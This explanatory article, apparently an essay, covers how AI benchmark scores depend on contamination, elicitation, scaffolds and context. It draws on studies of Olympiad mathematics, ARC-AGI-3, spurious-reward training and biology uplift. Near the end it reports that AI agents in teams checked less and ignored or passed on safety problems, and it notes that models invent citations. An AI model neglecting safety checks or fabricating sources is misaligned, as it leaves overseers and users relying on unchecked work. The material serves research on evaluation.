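A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is the computation used in its pretraining. The score from guessing is r, and cₑ is the amount of computation (on the log scale) at which models begin to do better than guessing. Above that point, accuracy rises in a straight line with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random noise. The average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same computation is θ, which was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

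The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models, many of which had scored no better than guessing, improved a lot, while newer ones improved only a little. This would be expected if the newer models had already been trained on similar material.

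An invented example shows how a lead can disappear in this way. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and two models, Elm and Oak, have both learned the facts needed for 600 of them. Elm's training included few multiple-choice questions, so it picks the right option for only 240 of the 600. It guesses on the other 760 and gets a quarter of them (190) right, for a score of 43%. Oak's training included many multiple-choice questions, so it picks the right option for 480 of its 600. It guesses on the other 520 and gets 130 right, for a score of 61%.

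The evaluators now fine-tune both models on the same quizzes until neither has trouble with the format. Each model gets its 600 questions right and guesses 100 of the remaining 400 correctly, so both score 70%. Oak's earlier 18-point lead came entirely from practice with quizzes.

The procedure does not make all models score the same. Ash, a third model, handles the format perfectly but has learned the facts for only 400 questions, so it scores 55% both before and after the practice. Ash scores 12 points higher than Elm on the original test, but 15 points lower after both have practiced.

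Two further experiments support the researchers' explanation. In one, they fine-tuned older models on task material and compared them with untouched copies. The fine-tuned models led by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the advantage that newer models had shown. The lead disappeared after both groups received the same further fine-tuning.

In the other experiment, the researchers changed only the format. They used HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC, a set of school-level questions unrelated to Chollet's test of the same name. Newer models had no lead when the researchers checked which answer each model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. A lead of 11 or 12 points appeared when they listed all four options and asked the model to pick one. On MMLU, the lead vanished when they stopped listing the options. Memorised questions would be a poor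 explanation for a lead that depends on the format.

The adjustment also changed the ranking of model families. Previously, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models, whose developers had used data unlikely to contain much quiz material, did no better than guessing. After the adjustment, all three families scored about the same for a given amount of computation. The improvement in scores per unit of computation since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

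The result is compatible with real progress in AI, because it concerns what models achieve with equal computation, and developers have used far more computation over time. The researchers also found that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights closely matched a Llama 2 model with 70 billion, which makes the same performance much cheaper to use. They found the same pattern on five harder benchmarks and in 36 chat models, but all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and practice at multiple-choice questions cannot explain the mathematical proofs of 2026.

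The study also matters for forecasting. Researchers say that an ability "emerges" when small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly do. This is worrying because it suggests that we can't use tests on today's models to predict what slightly larger ones will do. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing until their pretraining reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. After the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, that threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, less than a tenth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation between models before fine-tuning and 95% after.

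The sudden rise on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a smoother scoring method, although some critics had blamed apparent emergence on scoring that gives no credit for near misses. Many of the smaller models had probably learned some of the facts but could not yet use them in a multiple-choice test. An evaluator who tested such a model without giving it any practice would have wrongly concluded that it lacked the knowledge.

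### When random rewards improved a model

Developers also use benchmark scores to judge training methods, and the base model's data can make those scores badly misleading. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. The method gives each of several answers to a problem a reward of 1 or 0, then trains the model to favour answers with above-average rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points.

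The researchers then replaced the correct rewards with worse ones. Rewarding any answer that appeared in the requested box, right or wrong, raised accuracy by 13.8 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points. When they assigned rewards at random, accuracy still rose by 21.4 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model or the training procedure.

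Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly failed to improve or got worse when trained with these spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on other models. This was a problem for the field because many papers on reinforcement learning had drawn their conclusions mainly or entirely from Qwen.

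Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason by writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers even though it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90%.

In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attributed this to clipping, a rule that limits how far one training step can change the probability of a word. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a word that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never applies. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, but clipping stops more of the upward pushes on unlikely words than on likely ones. Over many steps, the model does more of what it already tended to do.

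Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen already tended to recite memorized text. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could reproduce the rest of any problem from LiveMathBench, whose problems were newer than the Qwen model. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made the model collapse.

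Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for where the network retrieves memorised answers. They copied internal activity from the Qwen model trained on spurious rewards into the original model, layer by layer, to see which layers brought back the correct answers. The results suggested that retrieval happens in layers 18 to 20. By strengthening or weakening particular units there, they could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated problems. They found the same pattern in the later Qwen3-8B, but no memorisation in Llama or OLMo.

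Memorisation probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but it does not explain every gain. Yan and colleagues saw some of their largest gains on MinervaMath, yet in Wu and colleagues' test Qwen could complete only 0.37% of that benchmark's truncated problems, hardly more than on clean material. Part of the gain may also come from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the original model did much better without the standard chat formatting, and that much of the apparent learning only brought the model up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several such papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original when the original gets a few worked examples in its prompt.

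Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both main explanations. They calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and they found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. On their account, the model's strength matters most. A strong model produces few wrong answers, so random rewards seldom reinforce one and do little damage.

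Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that account using OLMo 2, whose developers have released copies saved at many points in training. The model trained first on a broad corpus, mostly web text, and then on a curated mixture that included task-focused material. They took one copy from the end of the first stage and another from shortly after the start of the second. They trained both on the same saved answers with the same random rewards, so neither copy could benefit from luckier rewards or better answers. On answers written by the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. On answers written by the earlier copy, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6.

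In the best of 16 runs, the later copy rose from 13.5% to 80%. The average across runs is a better guide than this figure, because picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers. But the problems were synthetic, so leaked test questions cannot fully explain the gain. The variation between runs may help reconcile this result with Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards gave only unstable improvements on generated arithmetic.

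Mao and colleagues also compared two copies of OLMo that each scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Mao and colleagues define a model's reachability as the highest performance one can expect from it after further training with given methods and a given budget. Reachability matters for anyone assessing the risks of a model with public weights, because a short training run could raise its score far above the original test result.

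*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved, because the studies used different prompts, models and forms of clipping. But every explanation depends on what the base model had learned before reinforcement learning began, whether that was the test problems, a habit of writing code or general strength in mathematics. The 21-point gain on Qwen could not, by itself, show whether the method had taught the model anything. Similarly, even a full description of the "general-purpose reinforcement learning" that Wei credited for OpenAI's Olympiad result would not have shown how much of that result came from the base model.

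### What outsiders can do without seeing the data

The simplest precaution is to test the model on problems that did not exist when it was trained. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest by 10.2 points, two-thirds of the gain from correct rewards. On the 2025 contest, written after the model's training data ended, the spurious rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

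Using new test problems ensures that the training data contained no copies of them, but a model may still have trained heavily on similar problems, as Ficek and colleagues' contest model did. Once the new problems are public, they can enter the training data of later models. Difficulty also varies from year to year, and the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad was unusually easy.

A program that generates problems, like Wu and colleagues' arithmetic generator, can produce unlimited new ones. But Chollet advised against such tests because a developer can use the same generator to produce unlimited practice material. Wu and colleagues could rely on theirs because the Qwen models were older than the generator. A developer training a model today could include the generator's output in the training data.

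Evaluators can also look for signs of memorisation without seeing the training data, by cutting problems short, as Wu and colleagues did, or by rewording them. Schaeffer and colleagues found another sign when they made models choose words more randomly. The scores of lightly contaminated models fell by roughly half, while those of heavily contaminated models fell by up to 97%, because one wrong word can derail a recited solution. These checks take little effort, but they mainly detect word-for-word memory, so a model that passes may still have trained on thousands of near-copies.

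A private test set, such as Chollet's 200 unpublished tasks, protects the questions for longer but does less to hide what kind of questions they are. Developers need some public examples to know what the test involves, and they can write or generate many more in the same style. With private tests, outsiders also have to trust whoever keeps the questions, rather than the developer, because they can't check whether the questions are good. And if evaluators test a model on the developer's own servers, the developer receives the questions.

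Equal fine-tuning is the only one of these remedies that deals directly with practice, but it is also the most demanding. In the first version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) acknowledged that evaluators may lack the computing power, and that enough suitable training data may be expensive or may not exist. Evaluators also need to be able to train the model, which usually requires its weights.

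Contamination also makes the effect of fine-tuning harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. The models with little contamination got better at predicting the test solutions, while those already trained on more than ten copies of these solutions got worse. The contaminated models were learning some mathematics but also forgetting memorised solutions. An evaluator who did not know about the copies could easily have concluded that fine-tuning had damaged the model.

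The hardest case is a developer with practice material that nobody else has. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledged that it would be difficult to correct for this with their method, because evaluators cannot give every model the same preparation without the data. OpenAI's curated mathematics may well be such material.

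## How much depends on the way a system is run and used?

The same weights can give very different results depending on how people run them. Outsiders who see a score often don't know how long the model worked, how many attempts it made or who picked the winning attempt. Someone judging the risks also needs to know who will use the model, with which tools and for what purpose.

### Tao's altered exams

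After the 2025 Olympiad, Tao warned against treating AI capability as "a singular quantity", as if every task were either within the reach of current tools or beyond it. He thought capability varied widely, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help a tool receives and on how people report the results.

He asked readers to imagine that the leader of an Olympiad team, who is often a professional mathematician, could change the rules for the team's six students. Each change has an equivalent for AI systems.

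| Change to the exam | Equivalent for an AI system | What outsiders knew about the 2025 gold medals |
|---|---|---|
| Students get days for each problem, or a machine that fits months of thought into one session | More test-time compute | Both systems kept to the time limit, but neither company published the amount of computation |
| The leader rewrites the questions in a more convenient format | People translate the problems into a formal language | Both systems read the official text |
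| Students may use calculators, textbooks, proof-checking software and the internet | A scaffold with tools | OpenAI said it had allowed none |
| All six students work on a problem together | Several copies of a model share their progress | OpenAI mentioned a "multi-agent component", and Google's system explored several solutions at once |
| The leader suggests good approaches and steps in when a student pursues a bad one | Hints in the instructions, or human guidance during the run | Google gave general hints |
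| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | The system writes many answers and submits one | Each system submitted one answer per problem, but the number of discarded drafts is unknown |
| A team that does badly withdraws, and nobody hears that it took part | A company announces only its successes | Unknown |

The students still write every solution themselves, but Tao thought that a team that did not always reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these conditions. He therefore distrusted simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, when the competing companies had chosen their own test conditions.

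The time limit of four and a half hours allows every student roughly the same amount of thought, but a company can run one copy of a model or a thousand for that time. Two other companies' results in 2025 departed more obviously from the students' conditions. Riehl's article in Scientific American reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs of five problems and ByteDance solved four. People had to rewrite the questions to suit those systems, which then needed days to answer them.

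Silent withdrawal, by contrast, changes only what the public hears. Suppose ten companies each enter a system with a 10% chance of gold, and only the winners announce their results. There is about a 65% chance that at least one will win gold. If one does, the public will read about the medal but not the failures, and will probably think the winning system is much more reliable than it is.

### What outsiders got out of a model already on sale

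Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) showed how much it can matter. Huang and Yang used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the Olympiad, without training it further.

MathArena had already tested this model under fairly generous conditions. In each of its four attempts at a problem, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and human graders marked the winner. According to Epoch AI, the tournament used ten to a hundred times as much computation as a single answer, and MathArena's testers thought it had improved the results significantly. Gemini still earned only 31.6% of the marks, the 13 points that Marcus and Davis found unimpressive. In the same kind of test, xAI's Grok-4 earned 21.4% and OpenAI's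 GPT-5 earned 38.1%.

Huang and Yang suspected that Gemini was running out of tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning. It could use at most 32,768 per request, and proving even a trivial fact could take a few thousand. It almost always reached the limit on its first draft, and most of those drafts were poor.

Their scaffold spreads the work over many requests. The model writes a solution, then gets a fresh allowance to review and improve it. The scaffold then instructs the same model to act as a grader and look for mistakes without trying to fix them. The grader sorts the mistakes into critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps in justification. The model can check this report for false alarms before revising the solution, and the cycle repeats. The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes the grader five times, and gives up on one that keeps failing.

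With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved the same five problems as OpenAI's and Google's experimental systems. All three failed on problem 6. Gemini gave the obvious answer of 4,048 and tried to prove that no smaller number would work, although much smaller ones do.

In the first version of the experiment, Huang and Yang told the model to use induction on problem 1 and coordinates on problem 2. These hints supplied a little of the mathematics, because choosing a method is part of solving an Olympiad problem. Huang and Yang argued that such general hints only narrowed the search, and the model later solved both problems without them by using more computation, which is good evidence that it didn't need the help. They also describe running the procedure "some number of times", which makes it hard to tell how much the grading cycle helped and how much repetition did.

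A later test is more convincing because other people ran it. MathArena ran the published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. The contest was held after the code came out, so nobody could have tuned the scaffold to its problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% by itself, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human contestants. With the scaffold it scored 94.5%, enough for third place.

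If a commercial model could solve the same five problems with better instructions and more computation, the Olympiad medals alone don't show that OpenAI or Google needed a new training technique to win them. The companies' techniques may still have been important, for instance by making a model reliable without an elaborate procedure built around it. The results also weaken the case that models on sale were far below gold standard, because Gemini's 13 points only measured its performance under MathArena's conditions.

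Scaffolds also help with research mathematics. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes IMProofBench, a system built around a ChatGPT model that can consult a "council" of other companies' models when it gets stuck. It scored six or seven out of ten, the best of the systems tested, but at a significant cost. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said that a basic model may dismiss an unsolved problem as too hard or invent a citation, and that a scaffold keeps the model working.

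### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the chance that 32 attempts all fail is 0.9³², or about 3.4%, so the chance of at least one success is about 96.6%. A developer could accurately report either 10% or 96.6% for the same model and problem.

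The higher figure is useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer. A person who picks one of the 32 at random will still be right only 10% of the time. In programming contests, the grader identifies correct answers by running each program and returning a score. In a proof contest, the system has to judge its own work. In Scientific American, Riehl compares this to letting several students work separately and then agree on which solution to hand in.

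The quality of the judging can matter a lot. Suppose 10% of a model's proofs are right, and its grader passes 90% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, the grader passes 90 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so only half of the proofs that pass are right.

Now suppose that a proof has to pass five times, as in Huang and Yang's scaffold. If the grader's mistakes are independent, a right proof passes all five times with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and a wrong one with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. More than 99.9% of the proofs that pass all five times are then right, but the model has to write about 17 proofs, on average, for each one that does.

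Real graders won't do this well, because their mistakes are not independent. A model that overlooks a subtle gap once will often overlook it again, especially if the same model wrote the proof. Huang and Yang reported that their grader seldom missed a critical error and that a few more runs would usually catch one it had missed, but they did not measure this. OpenAI's Wei similarly said that the Olympiad model "knew" it had no correct solution to problem 6. Epoch AI considered this plausible, since language models are decent judges of contest proofs.

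The formula also assumes that each attempt has some chance of success, which may not be clear from an average score. One model might have a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both would average 10% on a single attempt. With 32 attempts per problem and a perfect grader, the first would score about 96.6% and the second would still score 10%. An outsider who sees only the single-attempt average can't tell how much repetition would add, but results for each problem over several attempts would give a fair idea.

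### Two scores for the same model

Factors other than extra computation can also greatly change a score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small turn-based games as a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. The foundation's human testers could solve all of them, whereas the leading AI models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

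ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model, Astra, in two scaffolds (called "harnesses" in the paper). In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations, so that the model can continue from earlier work. ARC Prize tested Astra at several settings for how much it reasons.

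| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the adapted harness with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. At maximum reasoning, the test also cost less in the adapted harness ($17,332) than in the standard one ($26,098). Astra did better because it no longer had to rediscover what it had already worked out, whereas the students in Tao's examples mostly do better because they get more resources.

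The later GPT-6.2 Astra shows the same pattern. It scored 100% in an adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A newspaper could truthfully report either that AI had completed the test or that it still failed nearly a third of it.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had argued about this over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that Sol had beaten complicated commercial video games in other harnesses, and that developers normally adapt a harness to the model they use. ARC Prize argued that a simple harness makes a model's shortcomings easier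 to see and treats all companies alike.

Each side is right about a different question. Testing a model with the features that customers will have shows what they can do with it. Holding the harness fixed is better for comparing models, or for finding out whether a model can decide for itself what is worth remembering. The standard harness also still shows differences between models that the adapted one no longer can. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor by almost eight points in the standard harness, while in the adapted one there was only a tenth of a point left to gain. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which seems the best solution.

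The title of The Next Web's article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. The adapted harness contains no knowledge of the games, and it preserves the model's own reasoning. A weak model in the same harness would produce little reasoning worth preserving. The score is a result of both the model and the harness, and a single run in a single harness can't show how much each contributed.

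Scaffolds that handle more of the task make this division harder still. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route-finder, a set of combat rules and a model of the guards' patrols. ARC Prize cautioned that its human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

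Even the builder of such a system may not be able to say which part was responsible for its performance. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 with a compressed version of an open Qwen model, running for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design, training and use, none of them decisive alone. A smaller model in a carefully built system thus scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra did in the standard harness, but the rules, hardware and scaffolds differed, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is better.

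### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A measured score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13 points, Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% were accurate measurements, but in each case someone got a higher score from the same weights by changing the conditions. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that nobody has yet found a good way to elicit it. Better scaffolds can also improve an old model's performance long after its developer has finished testing it.

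Some results, however, overstate a model's ability. A contaminated test can give a model a score far above its real ability, as happened with Schaeffer and colleagues' small models. A person who supplies hints or picks the best answer adds some of their own ability to the result. Selective announcements make lucky results look typical. Even a sound score is a lower bound only on what the model can do in the best conditions anyone has found, so an ordinary user can't infer from it what to expect from one question typed into a chat window.

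Mowshowitz accepted Tao's objections in July 2025 but thought they mattered mainly for comparing models with fairly close abilities. He likened the dispute to marking a horse's grammar when the news was that the horse could talk. He argued that almost any high-school student would score zero at the Olympiad even with extra time, teammates and a choice of the best answer. He also thought it was fair to run many copies of a model at once, since AI systems can do the same in real work.

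Mowshowitz is right about whether a system has an ability. Extra attempts can't produce a valid proof if the model never writes one, and the failures on problem 6 show that elicitation has limits. If a system has solved a problem without tools, outside information or human help, it can solve that problem given enough computation. But his argument depends on those conditions, and in July 2025 outsiders had only the companies' statements that they were met.

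Comparison also matters more than he suggests, because estimates of the pace of progress depend almost entirely on it. A reader who compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% would credit the new model with the whole improvement, though part of it came from the harness. A forecaster would also want to know how much effort a newly announced ability takes, because one that needs a thousand attempts and an expert to choose among them will affect fewer people than one that works at the first request.

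### Whether safety is a property of a model

The conditions in which a system is used also affect whether its abilities cause harm. In their March 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that questions about safety make little sense without a specified context.

One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be no different from an ordinary business email. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model that wrote the text never sees. A developer could train the model to refuse anything suspicious, but it would then refuse many honest requests, and a criminal could still get the text by describing an innocent purpose. More training can't solve this, because the requests don't contain the information needed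 to tell honest ones from criminal ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email filters and web browsers. They also wanted evaluators to consider marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine or other existing tools. A benchmark can't measure this because it depends on who is using the model. The same answer about chemistry adds nothing for a chemist, and may add nothing for a beginner who lacks the skill to act on it.

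If they are right, a model with impressive scores could make little difference to a particular group of users. Hong and colleagues tested such a case in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. Language models had been doing well on written biology tests, which raised the fear that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or only the internet, then had them attempt practical laboratory tasks chosen to represent the main steps in producing a virus.

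The models made no significant difference to the main outcome. Among participants who had them, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. But the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

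The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since models that did well on written questions did not clearly help people in the lab. It is weaker evidence that the models were harmless. Only about nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so the main comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help).

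The trial measured novices' skill at using the models as well as the models' knowledge of biology. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice which part of an answer matters. The user plays part of the role that a scaffold plays in a mathematics test, and a more skilled user might have got more from the same model. Similarly, Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what its user wanted. He thought it highly useful to people who knew how to draw out its intelligence. The trial therefore can't show what mid-2025 models would do for a trained biologist, or what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do for a novice.

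The context also varies in whether a model works alone or with others. Developers increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, and often combine several in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, published in November 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues compared such teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks to find out why a team can act less safely than one agent alone.

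Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human groups for people doing less when they assume someone else will act. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the others. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

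This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim more strongly than the biology trial does, because it shows a difference in conduct as well as in usefulness. An evaluator who had tested a single agent thoroughly could still have been wrong about a team of agents. The remedies that worked changed how the team was organised, without retraining any model.

The finding about mutual criticism seems at odds with Huang and Yang's results, where criticism from a second copy of the model turned failed proofs into correct ones. One possible explanation is that their grader's only job was to find errors, and no other part of the procedure could take over that job. Naming a safety lead assigns responsibility within a team in a similar way. But a proof is much easier to check than the safety of a consulting project, so the two results may be largely unrelated.

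### Abilities that are dangerous in many settings

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best when the model's contribution is ordinary and the context makes it dangerous, as with a phishing email. It is weaker when the model can do something few people can, such as find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write a program that exploits it. A model that could do this reliably would help attackers in many countries, with many targets and motives, so an evaluator would not need to describe each setting to see the danger. Defenders could use the same ability to repair software, so context still affects the balance of harm and benefit. But the ability would matter in nearly all of these settings, and a test of the model could detect it.

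Context is also a poor safeguard when the developer doesn't control it. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch how people use it, block some accounts and limit the available tools. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can choose a new scaffold or train the model further. An evaluator can then infer very little about actual use from the developer's intended use, and the model's capabilities are one of the few things the evaluator can still investigate.

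Narayanan and Kapoor wanted evaluators to keep testing models, as an early warning to defenders of what attackers might soon be able to do. This is compatible with treating safety as a property of the whole situation. A model that can't contribute to some harm even with excellent tools and a skilled user won't contribute to it in any context. If a model can contribute, evaluators need to look at who might use it and what obstacles they would face.

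It is hard to show that a model can't do something, because that requires an upper limit on its performance, and a test score usually gives a lower limit. MathArena's results in July 2025 suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of an Olympiad gold medal. Two researchers soon got gold-level proofs from the model, which was already on sale, by using a set of written instructions and repeated attempts. An evaluator who tests for a dangerous ability and finds nothing has to consider whether somebody else could elicit it with a different method.

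## How much can be learned by testing a system from outside?

Huang and Yang found an ability in Gemini 2.5 Pro that earlier tests had missed, without needing to know how Google had trained the model. Black-box testing of this kind works well for finding out what a system can do, but it is much less reliable for showing that a system will not fail.

### The case for black-box testing

An auditor checks a system against set criteria, such as a law or the developer's own claims. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare what an auditor could learn from a system's training data, its training procedure, its design without the weights, and the finished model. They conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the finished model.

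Cen and Alur's main reason is that the other kinds of access don't show exactly how the system behaves. Developers can get many different models from the same data by changing the settings or the learning method. The same procedure also produces different models if the data or the random starting weights change, and these models may differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness. An auditor who has read all the documents still has to guess which of the possible models the company ended up with, unless they can query the finished model. Cen and Alur compare querying the model to crash-testing a car. Having the weights is like being able to inspect every component as well.

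Black-box tests also work regardless of what is inside the system. MathArena could give the same Olympiad problems to models from Google, xAI and OpenAI without knowing how they differed. An auditor can also repeat a test after a company redesigns its model. The company need not reveal its code or data, so it has less reason to object that an audit would expose trade secrets or private information.

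Auditors can also test situations that have not arisen yet. Cen and Alur give the example of a New York City law, in force since 2023, that lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit normally uses records of past applicants, but many of them may not have stated their race or sex, and the rules forbid auditors to infer either. If too few records remain for a statistically significant result, the rules allow test data, so an auditor who can query the tool can invent applicants and see how it scores them.

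A human hiring panel would be hard to audit this way, because its members could easily hide their real preferences. Cen and Alur argue that the results of a black-box AI audit, by contrast, are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the company gives its customers the same model as it gave the auditor, with the same scaffold and settings. With black-box testing, outsiders don't have to rely on the developer's account of the training, but they still have to trust the developer about which system they are testing.

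Cen and Alur acknowledge that testing from outside has limits. Tests of a hiring tool might show that it scores women lower than equally qualified men, but not whether the developer knew about this or took reasonable care to prevent it. American law often considers intent when assigning blame, so auditors may need more than the model's outputs.

### Predicting success on new tasks

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, so a test is most useful if its results predict performance on other tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to make such predictions without any information about a model's training.

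The researchers began by rating test questions on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. One of their examples is a psychological test in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. The researchers also recorded how hard it was to get each answer by guessing.

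OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with theirs (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect).

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and built an ability profile for each. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they selected the questions whose demand for that knowledge was at least as high as any other demand. They worked out the share the model got right at each level of that demand and fitted a smooth curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this was 4.3.

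An ability defined this way depends less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same and its ability would still be 4.3.

This helps to explain why researchers have disagreed about whether AI can reason. The same model can score above 90% on an undemanding test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one, according to *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the work. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), from Cambridge Judge Business School, reports that the researchers concluded both sides were partly right, because their tests required different levels of the same abilities.

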